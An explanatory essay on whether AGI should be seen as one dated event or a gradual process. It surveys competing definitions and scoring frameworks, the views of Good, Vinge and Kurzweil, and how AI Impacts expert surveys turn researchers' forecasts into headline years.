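# AGI as a single event or a gradual process: what forecasters and the public expect

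## The terms, and where the picture of a single arrival came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Researchers, investors and governments have spent years asking when it will arrive. Anyone who asks this assumes that AGI is one thing, that it will arrive on a particular date, and that people will notice when it does.

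Films have long given exact dates for the arrival of intelligent machines. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, went into operation on January 12, 1992, and that Skynet, the machine enemy in the *Terminator* films, became intelligent on August 29, 1997. Musser adds September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released a model named Astra and said AGI might have arrived or be close.

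*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, rejects "when will AGI arrive?" as the question for policy and asks instead how to prepare for "a range of possible AI futures". Language models largely drafted the review, and the researchers checked it. It describes AGI as "a family of related concepts" with no single threshold. The researchers expect that a system with any given ability will probably exist first inside the company that developed it, and they doubt that laboratory tests could settle whether it has the broad abilities that matter most. So the first AGI might exist for some time before anyone outside the company knew about it, and perhaps before its developers were sure they had built it.

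### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI in use. OpenAI's charter sets the threshold at "most economically valuable work", without specifying which tasks count or how many of them make "most". Other definitions require a machine that chooses and pursues its own goals, or one that can take over AI research. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took a well-educated adult as their standard, divided general intelligence into ten domains such as reasoning, memory and perception, and scored AI systems on tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Their definition puts AGI at the top of a scale, so a machine can be partway there.

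People can therefore disagree about whether existing machines are already AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that large language models already were AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since long before the current boom, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first.

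Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. Musser treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Ben Goertzel, another early champion of AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point" on the way up. In ordinary talk, though, many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, which makes the supposed arrival of AGI sound much more drastic than it did in the older usage.

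Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects on society, whatever the machine's design. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often use a measurable version, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Neither revolution can be assigned a single date. Engineers might in principle finish an AGI on a particular day, but whether it is transformative depends on what firms, governments and households do with it afterwards.

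### What a timeline says

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, and a careful one spreads probability over many years. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of existing by the end of 2028, 50 percent by the end of 2036 and 80 percent by the end of 2060, with the remaining 20 percent covering later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. Her median year is 2036, because she gives AGI an even chance of existing by the end of that year. She has spread 40 percentage points over the eight years from 2029 to 2036, or about five points a year, so she sees only about a 5 percent chance that AGI will first appear in 2036 itself, though a newspaper would probably report that she "predicts AGI in 2036".

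A forecaster's spread of probability over dates measures how unsure she is about when AGI will arrive, but not how long the change will take. She might be certain that machines will go from mediocre to superhuman within a week and have no idea which week. Or she might expect gradual improvement over thirty years and have picked one point in that process to date.

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts with Paul Christiano in 2014, drew this distinction early. AI Impacts is a research project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California that gathers evidence on when and how human-level AI might come and what it would do. In *The AI Impacts Blog*, Grace (2015) listed among the project's premises that the details of the arrival matter. She wrote that having seven years to prepare differs from having seventy, and that "a weeklong transition is very different from a decade-long transition".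 A median forecast year estimates only the time left to prepare, not the length of the transition.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The picture of a single arrival is older than most of this vocabulary. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965), a British statistician, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is close to what people now mean by superintelligence. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good thought the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He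 thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build it within the twentieth century.

The word "first" is important because, in Good's story, everything else follows from one machine reaching ultraintelligence. He also put that threshold close to the human level. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary intelligence at all, he thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

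I. J. Good did not say how fast the intelligence explosion would be. His argument works equally well whether each machine takes ten years or ten minutes to design its successor. In his account, progress before the explosion is gradual. People and machines work in close partnership, their achievements by about 1980 attract large grants, and the ultraintelligent machine, once somebody builds it, learns much as a child does, by positive and negative reinforcement.

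The idea of a sudden arrival owes more to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" to a magazine column of January 1983. The version people remember is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk he gave ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it he predicted that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones, through computers that "wake up", large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He described this as an event and gave it a date range: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Unlike Good's range, which ended with the twentieth century, Vinge's has not yet passed.

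Vinge adopted Good's idea of a runaway intelligence explosion and added that it would bring a break in human understanding. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". John von Neumann had already used the word in a conversation about accelerating technology, which Stanislaw Ulam later paraphrased. Vinge commented that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Vinge thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye" and would probably surprise even the researchers who set it off. He imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters, then asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two) after that".

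This is about as clear a description of a single moment as the early literature offers, but it still includes a long lead-up. Vinge expected earlier signs, such as machines taking over higher and higher levels of work. He also suspected that the easiest route to superhuman intelligence was through better tools for human minds. People were already building such tools in 1993, mostly without recognizing them as steps toward superhuman intelligence. If it came that way, it would be hard to pick one day as its arrival.

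The inventor Ray Kurzweil kept the word "Singularity" but changed what it referred to. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his best-known book, Kurzweil (2005) defines it as "a future period" of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He gives the example of a lake where lily pads double in number every few days. While they cover less than 1 percent of the water, the owner sees no danger and goes on holiday. Seven doublings multiply the pads 128 times, so he comes home to a covered lake and dead fish. The pads kept doubling at the same rate, but the owner saw the lake only before and after his holiday. Kurzweil says technology grows in the same way. Mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", though to people with unenhanced brains it will look like "an acute and abrupt break in the continuity of progress".

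He named a year all the same. "I set the date for the Singularity", wrote Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, as 2045. The arithmetic behind that date is worth following, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) is a reconstruction of it:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, a billion times as much. One year's new hardware therefore performs at least 10²⁶ computations per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together.
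3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second on its own. One year's new hardware then has a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and this is where Kurzweil puts the Singularity.

AI Impacts saw no reason for a particular event to occur at a billion times human capacity, or why matching humanity in the early 2030s would not already be profoundly disruptive. The objection seems right, because nothing distinctive happens on the curve at 2045. Capacity in this calculation grows a billionfold in about a dozen years, so with steady growth a threshold a thousand times lower would have made the date four or five years earlier. The argument also needs software to keep pace with hardware. Kurzweil expected that it would, because brain science was advancing exponentially too, but AI Impacts noted that he never converted that progress into years.

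Nearly two decades later, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expected the Singularity around 2045. He calls it "this event" on the same page where he explains that the word "Singularity" is a metaphor and that no rate of change will become infinite. The book's jacket gives 2029 as the date for human-level machines, so 2045 is not his forecast for AGI. Kurzweil did more than any other writer to attach a year to the Singularity, and he expects human-level AI sixteen years before it, with superintelligence somewhere in between.

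Vinge described a moment, Kurzweil an accelerating process with a predicted date, and Good a process of unknown speed started by a single machine. Popular discussion blends these ideas, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, complained about the resulting "Singularity paste". Yudkowsky (2007) separates them into accelerating change (Kurzweil), an event horizon beyond which nobody can predict (Vinge), and an intelligence explosion (Good). He argues that the modest forms of these ideas support one another, but the strong forms tend to conflict. Smooth curves let a forecaster name a year, but if smarter-than-human machines speed up research, as Good supposed, the old curve stops being a guide. If Vinge is right, nobody can predict what replaces it.

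Kurzweil expects human-level machines well before 2045, his date for the singularity, so the difficulty applies to that date. It also applies to the everyday question about AGI, which combines Kurzweil's dates with the sudden change that Good and Vinge described.

### Whose expectations

Studies of what people expect draw on several groups, who differ in what they know and what they stand to gain. AI researchers know the technology firsthand. AI Impacts has surveyed them repeatedly, using its own milestones, "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor", instead of AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that expertise in building AI does not prove skill in forecasting it, since nobody has a track record on AGI, and that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

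Superforecasters, by contrast, are people, usually generalists, with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. Their skill at questions that resolve soon may not carry over to an unprecedented change decades away.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold combine predictions from large numbers of people, who can revise their answers the day a new model comes out. Whoever writes a question must also write its resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether and when the event has happened. These criteria replace a vague idea with one that can be checked and is usually narrower, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier.

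The leaders of AI companies see new systems months before anyone else and invest enormous sums based on what they see. They are also selling the product, so when one of them gives a date for AGI, they are partly addressing investors. The general public has neither inside knowledge nor a forecasting record, but it includes the voters and workers who will have to live with the result. Pollsters who ask the public about AGI must either explain the term or let each person answer based on their own understanding of it.

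## Five things "AGI as an event" can mean

Someone who calls the arrival of AGI an event could be making any of five claims:

1. A threshold: a machine meets some stated definition of AGI, and it first does so on a particular date.
2. A discontinuity: AI ability jumps far above its earlier trend. AI Impacts measures such a jump by how many years of ordinary progress it equals.
3. A fast takeoff: AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in a short time.
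4. A sudden social effect: AI changes work, politics or daily life sharply within a short period.
5. Public recognition: people broadly agree, at the time or afterwards, on the date when AGI arrived.

In a story like Vinge's, all five happen at about the same time, so nobody needs to say which one they mean. They could also happen decades apart, and some might never happen.

### How the claims come apart

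A machine can cross a threshold for AGI without much else happening. In August 2025 the consultancy Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals on its own by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools, and predicted that it would come in four stages. Thirteen months later, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* announced that OpenAI's Astra had reached the lowest stage. According to Forrester, Astra loses what it has learned when a session ends and is a poor collaborator. Few others accepted the date. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published the same month, found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

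A discontinuity can also occur far from any threshold. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a system must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives those two models 0.43 percent and 0.18 percent, respectively. Within months, Astra scored 62.7 percent. Other models had made part of that gain by then, so the rise was very quick but not a single leap. Still, AGI Society reports that the test's makers warn against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI.

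A fast takeoff doesn't require a jump. Suppose AI ability has doubled every year for thirty years, and the best human experts are twice as able as ordinary ones. If the trend continues, machines will go from the level of ordinary experts to that of the best in one year, and two years later they will be four times as able as the best. A jump could also happen without a fast takeoff, if a new method brought machines to human level ten years early and progress then stalled for a generation.

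The acceleration might also begin before any machine qualifies as AGI. Benjamin Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) that AI able to automate AI research could come before AI that can do most other jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that does all AI research and development without people. The paper lists it among several kinds of AI, some of which could arrive before AGI and some after.

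Another kind on their list is "Pandemic AI", which can design and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Such a machine could be bad at most jobs and still affect society very suddenly. Conversely, a machine might meet a definition of AGI and change little. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, argue that definitions should concern what a system could do, because legal or social obstacles may keep people from using it. According to the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to depend on long-term diffusion.

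The date that the public comes to recognize as AGI's arrival may be one on which little happened. Schoolbooks put the fall of the western Roman Empire in 476, when a general deposed a boy emperor who controlled little beyond Italy. The empire had been declining for a long time, and historians chose that year because they needed a convenient date. Future historians may choose a date for AGI in the same way, perhaps the release of a famous product.

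### Ten abilities and a heap of sand

Most forecasts rely on the threshold sense, in which the date of AGI depends heavily on how AGI is defined. Suppose general intelligence consists of ten abilities, and machines reach human level in one of them every two years, starting in 2022 and finishing in 2040. A forecaster who thinks AGI means human level in half of the abilities will date it to 2030. Another who requires nine will say 2038, and a third who requires all ten will say 2040. All three agree about what machines will be able to do each year, yet a survey that recorded only their dates would show a ten-year disagreement.

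Real definitions are this ambiguous. If the "most" in OpenAI's charter means more than half of the work, the threshold in the example is six abilities, reached in 2032, but if it means nearly all, the year is 2038. Around New Year 2026, Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed, though she was applying the same definition to the same model.

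Philosophers have discussed this sort of difficulty since antiquity as the paradox of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. Applying that rule a million times implies that a million grains are not a heap either, which is absurd. Yet nobody can name the grain at which the rule fails. Some philosophers think there is a sharp boundary that we cannot know. Others think there is no sharp boundary, only borderline cases between the clear ones. Both camps agree that a million grains, suitably piled, make a heap.

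Unlike a heap of sand, AGI has to be judged on more than one quantity. Todd notes that the range of tasks a machine can do and its skill at each are both continuous, so any threshold for "general enough" is arbitrary. He considers the human level the natural place to draw the line, but people then have to decide which humans they mean. Todd thinks that beating randomly chosen people is not very interesting, since employers hire specialists.

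Even a numerical pass mark would not settle the matter. Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in a standard setup and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. If the threshold for AGI had been 80 percent, the same model would have failed or passed depending on the software around it. Musser suggests that anyone who draws a precise line has simply "decided enough is enough".

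Borderline cases of AGI cause trouble only when AGI is near. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made this point in June 2026 by comparing AGI to the destination of a drive to the Bay Area, which is clear until the driver gets close. A driver leaving Chicago can head west without deciding whether San Jose counts as the Bay Area, but the passengers may well start arguing about it when they are an hour away.

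Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, made a similar argument in 2026, calling AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When the term came into use in the early 2000s, AI meant programs that filtered spam or read zip codes, and all of these ideas were so far off that one term could cover them. If AI had progressed smoothly from the intelligence of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met the various definitions at about the same time. Instead, its abilities have developed very unevenly, and the best systems now meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'. Toner notes that serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and in February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

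All this disagreement is moderate evidence that AGI is near, rather than that the concept is empty. If the concept were empty, people should have disagreed just as much when machines were weak, but hardly anyone took IBM's chess computer Deep Blue for a general intelligence in 1997. The disagreement grew as the machines improved, as we would expect from Irving's comparison. The evidence isn't stronger because the money and publicity attached to the term "AGI" have grown too, giving people other reasons to argue. "Near" here means near the closest edge of the cloud. In the example of the ten abilities, the argument would start in 2030 and could last ten years.

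Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the release of Astra, draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that the dispute would have ended if a machine had reached AGI, so the continuing dispute shows that AGI is not here yet. This treats reaching AGI and public recognition of it as the same event. Where the boundary is vague, machines can meet one definition after another while people keep arguing, at least until a machine meets the strictest definition.

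Toner suggests replacing "AGI" with the specific milestone that matters for the argument, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Each is narrower than AGI, though people will probably still disagree about what counts as "fully" automated.

### Levels in place of a line

Other researchers still use the term "AGI" but define it with a scale instead of a single threshold. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine existing definitions and proposed grading systems by performance and generality. The table shows their levels, with a few of their example systems from that year.

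| Level | Performance, compared with people | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
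| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that standard on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. From level 2 upward, the comparison is only with people who have the relevant skill, so a machine's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. The researchers first called level 4 "Virtuoso" and later renamed it.

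People who disagreed about whether AGI existed were often talking about different levels of this scale. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI, under which the language models of 2023 already qualified, at level 1. They put several of the best-known definitions at level 2 and OpenAI's at level 4.

Dividing AGI into levels still leaves the threshold for each level vague, just as the single threshold for AGI was. The researchers declined to say what share of tasks a system must pass to reach a level. They expected "a very high percentage", but probably not 100%, since people are not good at everything either.

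*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind framework, replaces the levels with a profile of ten cognitive faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. It proposes giving machines and people the same unpublished tasks and recording, for each faculty, the percentage of people the machine beats. In its hypothetical profiles, a system might fall below the human median in one or more faculties, exceed it in all ten, or reach the 99th percentile in all ten. The paper gives no scores for real systems, partly because good tests of several faculties do not yet exist.

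The human standard also changed, from the skilled adults used by Morris and colleagues to the representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education that Burnell and colleagues propose. A machine could beat the median member of that sample at everything and still be worse at accounting than the median accountant. Three researchers worked on both frameworks, including Shane Legg, who helped popularize the term AGI.

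### One score for ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues did score real systems. They took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The points for each ability are split among narrower skills. Mathematics, for instance, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. The framework describes tasks and gives examples, and human graders use the best tests available at the time to judge whether a system can do them.

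| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total of 57 comes from very uneven abilities. It has full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which graders test with requests such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. A machine with 5 or 6 points in every ability could have the same total but have very different abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system with no long-term memory could score 90 and still be crippled by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile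 alongside the total. They also warn that developers can hide a weakness behind a strength, for example by feeding a model a very long text each time to make up for its inability to remember.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definitions, reads this one strictly. Under this reading, AGI requires parity across the full profile, so the systems that Hendrycks and colleagues tested do not qualify, however high their best scores are.

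The total also depends on how one averages. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for complete failure in another. He uses a family of averages instead:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $p$ controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more, and in the limit of very negative $p$ only the weakest ability counts. (The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, where the geometric mean replaces it.) Fourati averages the results over all values of $p$ between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 (one point above the total in the table) to 24. These lower scores depend on the range of $p$ he chose, so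 neither 24 nor 57 is the true distance to AGI.

The averaging rule can determine whether progress looks sudden. In the example of the ten abilities, suppose each ability scores 0 until machines reach human level in it and 100 from then on. The ordinary average rises by ten points every two years until 2040. A score based only on the weakest ability stays at 0 until 2040, then jumps to 100. Someone following the second score would report a discontinuity in AI progress, although the machines improved at a steady rate.

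Hendrycks and colleagues' project website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4 with suitable software around it to score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted it would get full marks in every ability. He also guessed that full marks would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, turn this scale back into a date by asking when a company will publicly release a model that scores above 95. Khoja, who worked on the definition, gave this a 50 percent chance by the end of 2028 and 80 percent by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering could probably close most of the gaps, but long-term memory storage would need a breakthrough. If they are right, the date of AGI by this definition could depend on one discovery.

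### Crossing a vague boundary quickly

None of this shows that the change will be slow. Baldness is as vague as being a heap, since nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to count as bald. But a barber can take a man from a full head of hair to bald in twenty minutes. His friends can easily say which day he became bald, even though there was no exact moment when it happened.

The same is true of the ten abilities if they arrive faster. If machines reached human level in one ability each month from January 2030, AGI would arrive in May if it required half of the abilities, in September if it required nine, and in October if it required all ten. These definitions are as vague as before, but the choice among them would move the date by only five months, and most people would be content to say that AGI arrived in 2030. Vagueness means the threshold has no single correct date, but it is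 not evidence against a discontinuity, a fast takeoff or a sudden social effect.

How long the crossing takes is therefore a question of fact. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought machines had met their undemanding definition by 2023. More than three years later, machines still have not met the stricter ones. Counted from the loosest definition, the crossing has already taken longer than the "month or two" of Vinge's talk. The rest could go faster. Morris and colleagues warned that progress between levels might be uneven, and that a machine able to learn new skills might reach the next level particularly quickly.

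## How surveys of AI researchers turn a process into a date

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask when the transition to AGI will be complete, not how long it will take. AI Impacts has run the best-known series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still described the 2024 results as "coming soon", but Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports one of them. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences answered in December 2024. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize for each, until about 2054. AI solved one of the seven in September 2026.

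The 2023 survey best shows how such a date comes about. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first reported the results, and a peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues followed under the same title in October 2025.

### From three numbers to a curve

In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to every researcher it could reach who had published the year before in any of six leading venues, five of them conferences and one a journal. It received 2,778 responses. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions and answered those about timing with three pairs of numbers, each pair consisting of a year and a probability. Turning the pairs into one date took four steps:

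1. Half the respondents received three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and wrote down how many years would pass before the milestone became that likely. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and wrote down a probability for each.
2. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, from which they could read off that person's probability for any year.
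3. They averaged everyone's curves, year by year.
4. They reported the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

The curve in step 2 is a cumulative gamma distribution:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1} e^{-x}\, dx$$

Here $F(t)$ is the probability that the milestone has happened within $t$ years of the survey. $k$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and $\Gamma(k)$ scales it so that it rises toward 1. For each person, the researchers chose the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimized the squared differences between the curve and the three answers.

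With only two adjustable numbers, the curve usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 data and found that in the worst fits, the curve matched two of a respondent's answers and the third had almost no effect. One respondent gave a milestone a 90 percent chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98 percent. When Adamczewski instead used curves that pass through all three points, the average hardly changed.

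Averaging probabilities instead of years matters much more. Some respondents wrote "never", which the survey team entered as 100 million years. Among people who gave years, the median answer for when high-level machine intelligence would be 90 percent likely was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because they can only range from zero to 100 percent.

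### Every task and every occupation

Some respondents get a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others get one about full automation of labor (FAOL), which is reached when "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and exclude work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage.

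These are the years in which the average curve reached 50 percent, as Grace and colleagues give them:

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap is strange. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. FAOL should then arrive no later than HLMI, or at least close to it. A difference between the two groups of respondents probably doesn't explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigned people to questions at random and both groups were large (1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL in 2023).

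Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap. If the two questions concern the same event, it is a framing effect, meaning that the wording changed people's answers. But the questions differed in ways that might have led respondents to imagine different things.

Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so someone who expected a war or a long ban on AI research could reasonably give a later date for FAOL. Such expectations would have to be very widespread to add 70 years by themselves.

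Before giving a date for all occupations, the FAOL group also gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably hesitate to say that machines can do every job.

Another possibility is that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The occupations they named give this only weak support. Computer and mathematical jobs came up most often, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, which involves more physical work, came third with 56.

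Finally, respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and given the date by which they expected firms to have replaced their workers. Even Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe FAOL as requiring "economic deployment", which the wording of the question rules out. If many respondents read it the same way, part of the gap reflects how long they expect adoption to take. They would then expect machines to cross the threshold around the middle of this century and the social effect to take several more decades.

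It is unclear from the answers how many people did this. AI Impacts could learn more by asking some respondents the FAOL question without first asking about the four occupations, and by asking them afterwards whether they had been thinking about what machines could do or what employers would do.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

A second framing effect comes from the first of the four steps. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years reached a 50 percent chance of HLMI in 2040, 17 years away. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities reached it in 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives both groups equal weight.

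The raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated show the same doubling. The median respondent asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50 percent answered 20 years, while the median respondent asked about the chance of HLMI within 40 years answered 50 percent. At the low end, one group gave HLMI a 10 percent chance within 5 years and the other gave it the same chance within 10.

The effect is just as large for a single ordinary job. Among respondents asked about fixed years, the median respondent gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to replace retail salespeople by 2043. In the other group, about 85 percent of respondents put the 50 percent point at 2043 or earlier, so the first group's median answer would have been near the late end of the second group's range.

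The survey again assigned the forms at random, so the two groups presumably held similar beliefs beforehand. Grace and colleagues had seen the effect in both earlier surveys, and they do not know which form is more accurate. Perhaps seeing a date 40 years ahead in the question makes 40 years seem a reasonable time to wait. Whatever the reason, most respondents evidently did not have a specific year in mind before they read the question.

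Comparisons between surveys are more reliable than the dates. AI Impacts repeats its questions almost word for word, so a bias in the wording should affect every survey in roughly the same way. Even the 2023 group with the later forecast expected HLMI in 34 years, compared with 37 years for the two groups combined in 2022. AI Impacts invited authors from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023, but the 2023 respondents from the original two held very similar views to the rest. Researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner during those fourteen months, in which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

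### A year that few respondents would choose

Averaging can also produce a date that hardly anyone believes in, or one that moves by decades when a few people change their minds. If half of the respondents are certain that a milestone will come in 2030 and the other half are certain of 2100, the average curve jumps to 50 percent in 2030 and stays there until 2100. If a few respondents then switch from 2030 to 2100, the curve doesn't reach 50 percent until 2100.

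For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of people who thought FAOL almost impossible by then and another who thought it almost certain. The 2023 survey's date for FAOL, 2116, depends partly on the relative sizes of these clusters. Views on HLMI also vary enormously but do not split into two clusters in the same way.

Adamczewski proposed a different summary. It pools the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, treating them as two versions of one question, and takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean. The table compares it with the original method. (Adamczewski's table has 2110 as the 50 percent year for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

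| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 results from averaging. When a sizable minority gives FAOL almost no chance for centuries, the mean cannot reach 80 percent until those people's curves start to rise. The median doesn't depend on how extreme they are, so it gives a much narrower range. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, so 2073 is also a defensible answer from the same data, 26 years later than the famous 2047.

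The middle column does not show how much respondents disagreed. The middle half of them gave anywhere from a 1 percent to a 60 percent chance that machines would be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048. Few seem to have realized how far apart they were. When AI Impacts asked researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, only 10 percent said "a lot".

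Adamczewski would rather that people quote two points, a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. In practice they usually quote only the earlier of the two dates AI Impacts publishes from its 2023 survey, which are 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey. Seven gave a date for human-level performance, of which six reported only HLMI and one reported both. Someone who relied on those six could easily have concluded that AI researchers expect machines to match people in 2047, without learning of the later date.

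### Who answers, and how much they know

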